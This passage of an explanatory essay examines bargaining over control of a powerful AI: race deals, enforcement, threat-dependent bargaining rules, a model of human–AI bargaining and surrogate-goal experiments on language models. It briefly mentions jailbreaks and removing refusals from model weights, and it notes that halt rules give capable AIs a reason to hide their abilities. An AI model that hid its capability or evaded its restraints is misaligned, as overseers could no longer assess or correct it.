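Restraints built into an AI are not reliable yet. Users regularly get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. The AI might also help with ordinary research that leads to a weapon that its owner could then use without the AI. Each new system would need the same restraint as the one that helped to build it. Patell and Guest warn that a restraint nobody could remove would also make it harder to correct an AI whose aims turned out to be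 wrong.

If the penalty is automatic, nobody has to persuade others to punish the winner. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to the winner's military data centres when sensors detect a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked a little like this, because a party could report a serious breach and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a rival could try to trigger the switch with false evidence. If a penalty of 38 fell on an innocent winner one time in ten, the winner would lose 3.8 on average.

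Patell and Guest recommend combining several weak measures. If the chips were worth 18, an automatic penalty 10 and the winner's reputation 5, the winner would lose 33 by breaking the deal. That would support a split of 55 and 45, worth 49.9 to each government beforehand, almost as much as an even split. The total of 33 is too high if the measures fail together, and they might, because a winner strong enough to recover its chips may also be able to disable the switch.

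### One AI with two owners

The governments could avoid having a winner by building a single AI together. Forethought also considers a jointly built, AI-run military force to enforce the terms. In the past, the temptation to seize control of such a force would have been too strong, but Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. It is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work, but is more hopeful than not.

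Under joint ownership, someone still has possession of the machines. A government that hosts the data centre and can seize it, or that can copy the system and retrain it, has the same fallback of 88 as the winner of a race.

The owners also have to decide whom the AI favours when they disagree about what will happen. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, an efficient AI acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided which owner's beliefs and aims were right, and it updates the odds with every observation. It therefore gives more weight over time to the aims of the owner whose predictions come true, as with Alice and Bob's cake.

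Suppose each government is 70 per cent sure that it would win a race. Waiting is then worth 56.9 to each of them, and no fixed division of 100 gives both that much. But they can bet on who would win. Once it is clear which government was right, the AI gives that government a weight of 0.7 and the other a weight of 0.3. With square-root utilities, the AI divides control in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the government that was right gets 84.5 and the other gets 15.5. Beforehand, each government values this arrangement as highly as getting 58.0 for certain, so both prefer it to waiting.

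The bet also makes the deal easier to enforce if the government that was right is the one that can deploy alone, because it would gain only 3.5 by doing so. But if the governments never race, nobody finds out who would have won. They would have to settle the bet on something observable, such as a test of both projects on an agreed date, and each would then have a reason to race before the test.

Critch and Russell add that such a contract can succeed only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. They also assume that the parties don't interfere with the AI once it is running, and leave the more realistic case to later work. A government left with 15.5 would have an obvious reason to interfere.

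### Attacking before falling behind

A government that expects to lose the race may decide to stop it by force. Suppose that a war now would leave each side with 20, another invented number. A government that is sure to lose the race would get 7 from the late deal, so it prefers war. More generally, a risk-neutral government prefers war when its chance of winning the race is below 15 per cent, and one with square-root utility prefers war when that chance is below 26 per cent.

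The favourite would much rather avoid the war, since it would lose over 70 points by fighting. It could promise its rival 30 points after the race, but by then it could take 88 by deploying alone, so the rival can't count on more than 12. The favourite could make up the difference by handing over something valuable now that it couldn't take back later. Otherwise, it would need to face a penalty for breaking its promise. An 80–20 split would match what the rival would get from war and would need a penalty of only 8, compared with 38 for an even split.

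Promises are less reliable if governments can change. Patell and Guest show that a rival will refrain from war only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no higher than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being overpowered. Under an even deal, the rival would lose 30 from war and 48 from being overpowered, so it would tolerate a risk of up to 62.5 per cent. With square-root utility, the limit is about 46 per cent.

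Real rivals are also unsure whether an AI could give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States would get there first, and whether it would use the advantage against them. A rival that gave each of these an independent 50% chance would put the risk at one in eight, far below either limit. Patell and Guest therefore think modest reassurance may be enough. They warn that some reassurances could alarm a rival. For example, new rules for AI weapons suggest that such weapons are coming.

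Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop an AI programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. In the example, an attack that worked half the time and otherwise left the attacker with 2 would be worth 11, less than the 12 that the favourite can promise without any penalty. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a rival's AI that was visibly improving itself very fast might look like a comparable threat. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

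Their third risk, besides war and losing the race, is that people lose control of the AI. This strengthens the case for settling early, even for governments that don't mind gambling. If a race had a one-in-five chance of leaving both sides with nothing, and an early deal removed that danger, waiting would be worth 40 on average instead of 50. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, so there may still be time for such a deal. They also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

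Rivals can get some of the gain without enforcement. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about making AI safe, as the United States shared a technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches with the Soviet Union. But safer AI also makes deploying alone more attractive. If accidents accounted for the whole loss from solo deployment and shared research eliminated them, the winner would get 97.8 by breaking an even deal, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise from 38 to 47.8.

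## Bargaining rules that reward threats less

Most of the deals worked out so far give the developer 88 or more because of what it could do without anyone's consent. The philosopher John Rawls denied that a just society could divide things that way. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement between free and equal people must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls concludes that "To persons according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice.

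Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a society's basic structure, so his objection doesn't cover every bargain. Someone selling a house can use a second buyer's offer to get a better price without treating anyone unjustly. But an agreement on what an all-controlling AI should serve would set the basic structure for everyone, which is much closer to the case Rawls had in mind.

Rules that count committed threats also give people a reason to look for new ways to hurt each other. Diffractor makes this point in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* about the coco value, which gives the same deal as Nash's game of chosen threats. If one party acquires an option that it is indifferent to using but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 not to use it.

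In the AI example, a developer that is the only party able to commit gets 97 by threatening to shut the others out, which would leave them with −10. If it found a way to shut them out that left them with −16 without lowering its own payoff further, it would get all 100. It would therefore have a reason to develop the new method, even though it would not expect to use it.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the coco value, that gaining an option never lowers a party's payoff. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent swerves. Once that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that he swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves him worse off. Diffractor therefore rejects the axiom. You might pay a lot to someone whom chance had locked into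 hurting you, but that doesn't justify paying as much to someone who could choose not to hurt you.

### An equilibrium as the fallback

Diffractor's first alternative is to set the disagreement point at an equilibrium of the game the parties would play without a deal. In that equilibrium, each party does what is best for itself given what the other does, and neither acts to improve its position in the talks. The parties split the surplus over that point equally.

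In the example, the fallback is then 88 and 2, and the deal is 93 and 7, the same as when neither side can commit. A crueller way of shutting the others out would not change the deal.

Under a bargaining rule that rewards threats, a party can end up worse off than if the talks had never happened. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a game in which each party gets 3 in equilibrium. One party can threaten an action that would leave it with 2 and its opponent with −3. If gains are measured against the threatened outcome, Nash's rule gives the threatener 4.75 and the opponent only 2.5. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion and should not use the threat as the baseline for their gains.

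An equilibrium fallback still includes any threat that a party would want to carry out. In the earlier sabotage case, the others do better by attacking than by letting the developer deploy unopposed, so the attack is part of the equilibrium and the deal remains 83.5 and 16.5.

The rule also rewards a party for changing what it wants, as a commenter on Diffractor's post points out. Suppose the developer hands the talks to an AI agent that it has trained to value shutting the others out at slightly more than the 4 points lost by doing so. The agent would want to shut them out if the talks failed. The fallback becomes about 88 for the agent and −10 for the others, and the deal is 99 and 1. The developer gets 2 points more than it would by committing to the same threat.

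Many games have several equilibria. Chicken has one in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does, and Diffractor knows of no principled way to pick one. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to more than two parties.

Treutlein describes a game in which the extension fails badly. Three parties get 5, 5 and 15 in equilibrium. The first two can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but that leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so every possible deal either leads the pair to leave or gives the third party less than its equilibrium payoff. Treutlein suggests a different fallback, which is the most a party could secure if the others made no threats but reached whichever compromise among themselves was worst for it. This lowers the third party's fallback from 15 to 5.

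### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed another rule, the ROSE value (for random-order surplus extraction), which Treutlein lists as worth reviewing. As a simple example, suppose the developer can carry out any of three options alone, and the others can do nothing except pay it.

| Developer's option | Developer | The others | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy for itself | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Shut the others out | 84 | −10 | 74 |
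| Share the AI | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Without any payment, the developer would deploy the AI for itself and get 88. Sharing gives the largest total payoff, so the others pay the developer 28 to share, just enough to bring its payoff to 88, and are left with 12. If the developer committed to a threat to shut the others out, it would get 97.

No other deal satisfies the following five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
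- The parties reach the largest possible sum.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
- The developer never loses by gaining an option.
- Giving the developer a costless way to destroy payoffs changes nothing.

The fourth is a weak form of the axiom that Diffractor rejects, limited to games in which the other side can't act.

To see why, suppose the developer can only share or choose a special option worth 88 to itself and 12 to the others. It can guarantee itself 88, the others are sure of at least 12, and the largest sum is 100, so the deal must be 88 and 12. Now let the developer also destroy any amount of either side's payoff, with no other effect. By the fifth condition, the deal stays the same. Deploying for itself is the same as choosing the special option and destroying 10 of the others' points. Shutting them out is the same as destroying 22 of theirs and 4 of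 its own. Both duplicate things it can already do, so adding them changes nothing. Finally, remove the special option and the power to destroy. The developer can't gain from losing options, so it gets at most 88, but it can still guarantee itself 88 by deploying. The others get the remaining 12.

If both sides can act, the ROSE value averages the results of two imaginary games, one for each order of moves. The party that moves first fixes its action, then pays the other to choose the response that makes their combined payoff as large as possible. The first party's payoff from an action is the largest combined payoff the action allows, minus what the second party would get by choosing its own best response without being paid.

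In the original example, the parties reach 100 only by joint decision. If the developer moves first, deploying is worth 90 − 2 = 88 to it and shutting the others out is worth 74 − (−10) = 84, so it deploys. The others then propose the joint deployment, give the developer its 88 and keep 12. If the others move first, adapting is worth 90 − 88 = 2 to them and obstructing is worth 64 − 70 = −6, so they adapt and secure 2, and the developer keeps 98. Averaged over the two orders, the developer gets 93 and the others get 7.

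If shutting the others out left them with −30 instead of −10, both the sum and their own payoff would fall by 20, so the threat would still be worth only 84. Unconditional harm cancels out in this way. But the developer gets 5 points less in the game where it could share the AI without the others' help, so the answer depends on whether the better deployment needs their cooperation or only their money.

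#### Conditional threats and several solutions

The cancellation fails if the harm depends on how the other side responds. In the game with three options, suppose the others can install a power cut-off that takes effect only if the developer refuses to share. Refusing would then give the developer at most 70. If the others move first, they secure 100 − 70 = 30 instead of 12, and the average deal becomes 79 and 21. If the cut-off would leave the developer with nothing unless it shared, they secure 40, and the average deal becomes 74 and 26. A harsher cut-off gains them no more, because 40 is all they get from sharing. A conditional threat is therefore worth only as much as the outcome it forces, whereas under the coco value its worth keeps growing with the harm. Most sanctions are conditional, so this is a serious gap.

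The rule can also give more than one answer if payoffs are not transferable. Suppose the fallback gives the developer 88 and the others 2, and the parties can choose among four deals or mix them by lottery: 88 and 12, 94 and 11, 97 and 8, or 98 and 2. The developer can get at most 98, and the others at most 12. A deal satisfies the rule if both sides fall equally short of their best, with the shortfalls compared at the rate at which the frontier trades one side's payoff for the other's.

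At 94 and 11, the developer is 4 short and the others are 1 short, so they fall equally short if 4 of the developer's points equal 1 of the others'. That rate fits the frontier because it lies between the exchange rates on either side of the deal, 6 to 1 and 1 to 1. By symmetry, 97 and 8 also qualifies. So do three lotteries, worth 95.5 and 9.5 (the midpoint of the two deals), about 93 and 11.2, and about 97.2 and 7. The parties still have to bargain over which of these five to choose, whereas Nash's rule gives only the midpoint.

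Another objection is that the ROSE value may not cover the cost of building the AI. A baker who has already baked a loaf, and would otherwise throw it away, gets almost nothing for it under the ROSE value, because a tiny payment is enough to make him hand it over. A developer that had no use for its AI except to share it would be in the same position. To avoid this, both would have to agree on a price before starting work.

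### The payoffs before the AI existed

A more radical change is to ignore what the developer can now do and start from the payoffs before the AI existed, which were 1 for the developer and 10 for the others. The AI then raises the total by 89, and splitting that gain equally gives the developer 45.5 and the others 54.5. Neither the developer's power to deploy alone nor any threat affects this deal. But the old payoffs are also a product of history. In the passage that Otsuka quotes, Rawls says that accidents of the past should not affect an agreement on basic principles, so he could object to these payoffs too.

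In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) also restricts the starting point for bargaining, excluding any advantage that a party gains by making others worse off. He rejects the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from what happens when people don't cooperate, and Harsanyi's to start from their threats. Gauthier calls his condition the proviso, which comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. Locke held that anyone who acquires something must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

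The proviso could apply here in more than one way. If it forbids deploying alone, the starting point is again 1 and 10. If it allows the developer to deploy but requires it to make up the 8 points the others lose, the starting point is 80 and 10, and an equal split of the surplus gives 85 and 15. It might also matter why the others lose those 8 points. A developer that seizes their resources gains by making them worse off, but one whose AI makes their work less valuable may not, even though the payoffs are the same.

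### A peaceful deal that leaves people worse off

The usual deal of 93 and 7 avoids fighting and waste, but it leaves the others with 3 points less than they had before the AI existed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, studies when this happens between humanity and an AI with goals of its own. Mohseni argues that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that can be less than they had before AI. This is an objection to the common hope that humans and AI will need each other and that both will therefore gain.

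In the model, the two sides divide one unit of resources. Humans held all of it before the AI came. The AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans need only a share h to be as well off as before. If the AI triples the productivity of resources, h is one third. The AI works at full output only if humans get enough to sustain the labour and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of that output, where θ measures its independence from humans.

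An AI that doesn't care about humans will pay at most what their cooperation adds, which is 1 − θ of its full output. Both sides can therefore be better off than without each other only if

h < 1 − θ.

(The share needed to keep the AI at full output must also be below 1 − θ.) With h at one third, the AI's independence must stay below two thirds. The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit, because greater capability raises what it gains from cooperating and from going without humans in the same proportion.

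Humans can also get their old payoff back by threatening to do damage. If they can destroy a fraction γ of the AI's full output when talks fail, the condition for this becomes h < 1 − θ + γ. Against a fully independent AI, they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its output, in which case the AI would have been better off without them. If the AI's output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, γ would fall from, for example, 40 per cent to 4 per cent.

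Something similar holds for the developer. An agreement that gives the others at least their old payoff of 10 leaves the developer with at most 90, so it will sign one only if going alone is worth less than 90 to it. Going alone is worth 88, so such a deal is just possible. If the developer's AI needed the others less and going alone were worth 95, the developer would not sign any deal that gave them 10. If they could obstruct the developer and lower its payoff from going alone to 70, such a deal would be possible again.

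People may not get a deal that restores them, even if one is possible. As the AI's bargaining power grows, the human payoff falls to the larger of two amounts: what humans get without a deal, and what the AI must pay to keep them working. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition on dependence held in 62 per cent of them, but an AI that did not care about humans left both sides better off in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not forecasts. Replacing Nash's rule with Kalai and Smorodinsky's made little difference to the result.

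#### Who holds the chokepoint, and when to halt

The AI's dependence on people helps only those it can't replace, because interchangeable suppliers undercut each other, as two chip makers would if the developer needed only one. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a group making up 5 per cent of the population controls a crucial input such as computing power and stays better off than before until the AI is about 92 per cent independent. At 50 per cent independence, everyone else already needs the AI to give their welfare a weight of about 0.8 in its own aims. This difference arises because the calculation assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the same bargaining power and as little to lose as the small group, they would need no weight at all at 50 per cent independence.

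Humans may be able to stop the AI before it becomes independent, and will do so if they expect a later deal to leave them worse off than they are now. In the AI example, the others have 10 before the AI exists. If they expect to end up with 7, they will halt the project if they can, and the parties will share 11 instead of 100. A developer that could commit in advance to a split of 89 and 11 would avoid the halt and gain 88 points. The others can secure such a promise more easily while they can still halt the project.

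Limited goodwill from the AI can make halting more common. In Mohseni's numerical example, humans halt inefficiently in 65 per cent of later situations if the AI doesn't care about them and in 86 per cent if it gives their payoff a weight of 0.8, because the AI's care also improves the early deal that humans want to protect. Inefficient halting disappears only when the weight passes about 0.995. A rule to halt any highly capable AI also gives every capable AI a reason to hide its ability, whether or not it means well, if detection is unlikely and hiding takes little effort. A company that expects regulators to stop it has the same reason to understate what its system can do.

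#### How much of this applies to people

Mohseni extends the argument to an AI that remains a tool. The people who control it are then the stronger party, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else. The results on leverage carry over well, because they require only two parties that have different aims and can affect each other.

The claim that the stronger party must be almost perfectly aligned with everyone else carries over less well, because it assumes that as capability grows, each extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the stronger party relative to the others. A few people who already control half the world's future may care little about controlling the rest, and could then give up 10 points with little loss. People who want power for its own sake, or who fear rivals, may be harder to satisfy.

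Competition could also erode goodwill. If developers that leave 10 per cent of their resources to others grow more slowly than selfish developers that keep everything, the selfish ones take over unless their expected penalty is at least 10 per cent of their resources. If inspectors catch half of the selfish developers, the penalty has to be at least 20 per cent.

Mohseni assumes but does not show that AI will need humans less and that the damage humans can do will shrink relative to its output. He also accepts that humans would keep what they had if a powerful AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. That exception does not apply in the AI example, where the others fall from 10 to 2 when the developer deploys alone.

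### Should committed threats count?

Some comments on Diffractor's post defend committed threats. One commenter argues that parties are free to choose how they will act if the talks fail, so committing to something harmful is one of their options. On this view, the fallback should reflect whatever would happen after a breakdown. If the developer has irrevocably instructed its AI to shut the others out, the others must choose between the deal and −10, so a forecast that starts from 88 and 2 misdescribes their choice.

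The same goes for rules that ignore the developer's power to deploy. A developer that can get 88 alone will refuse less unless law, conscience or force constrains it, and how much constraint is needed depends on the rule. The developer would accept 85 and 15 only if going alone carried a penalty of at least 3 points, and 45.5 and 54.5 only if the penalty were at least 42.5. It would accept 93 and 7 without any penalty, since 93 is more than it could get alone. If morality consists of rules that everyone gains by keeping, a fair deal might have to reflect each side's power, since the stronger side would otherwise have no reason to keep it.

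Critics can accept the forecast but deny that it shows what the others ought to get. A court or legislature that used it as a standard of fairness would lend its authority to whoever could do the most damage. The critics still have to explain who could make the developer accept a different outcome.

How people respond to threats also affects which threats anyone makes. Suppose only the developer can commit, and it knows the others will accept its 97–3 deal at most 69 per cent of the time. It then expects at most 93 from threatening, which it could get without a threat. The others lose nothing if this policy deters the threat. If the developer threatens anyway, they expect about −1, so they need to be able to convince it beforehand that they will follow the policy.

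### Threats against something harmless

Other researchers try to make failed talks less harmful without changing the terms of the deal. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, study surrogate goals, which a person gives to an AI agent so that others will threaten something the person doesn't really care about. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if his agent refuses and she carries out the threat.

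In the AI example, suppose a developer that alone can commit gets its 97–3 deal nine times in ten, and the talks fail the tenth time. The others' expected payoff is 1.7. If their agent treated some harmless waste of 4 points by the developer as just as bad as being shut out, the developer could threaten the waste instead. The others would then keep 2 if the talks failed, so their expected payoff would rise to 2.9, while the developer's would stay at 95.7. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this doesn't hurt the developer, and nobody has to judge beforehand who has the stronger position.

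Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and tried four ways to make language models treat the two alike. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) came closest, and a simple prompt worked much worse than the other methods. A three-step method did almost as well as fine-tuning. The model first decides whether the threat is a surrogate, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and then answers the translation without seeing the original.

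The three-step method affected the models' other behaviour least. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed their choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats.

The threatener must also believe that the agent really minds the surrogate threat. If the agent minds both threats equally, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so the agent may have to be slightly less willing to give in to the real one. In the experiments, the agent could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a matching surrogate is harder to find when the target can take countermeasures or when carrying out the threat would draw in a third party. Cutting off a data centre's electricity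 could involve both, since the developer might find another supplier and the cut might affect other customers on the same grid.
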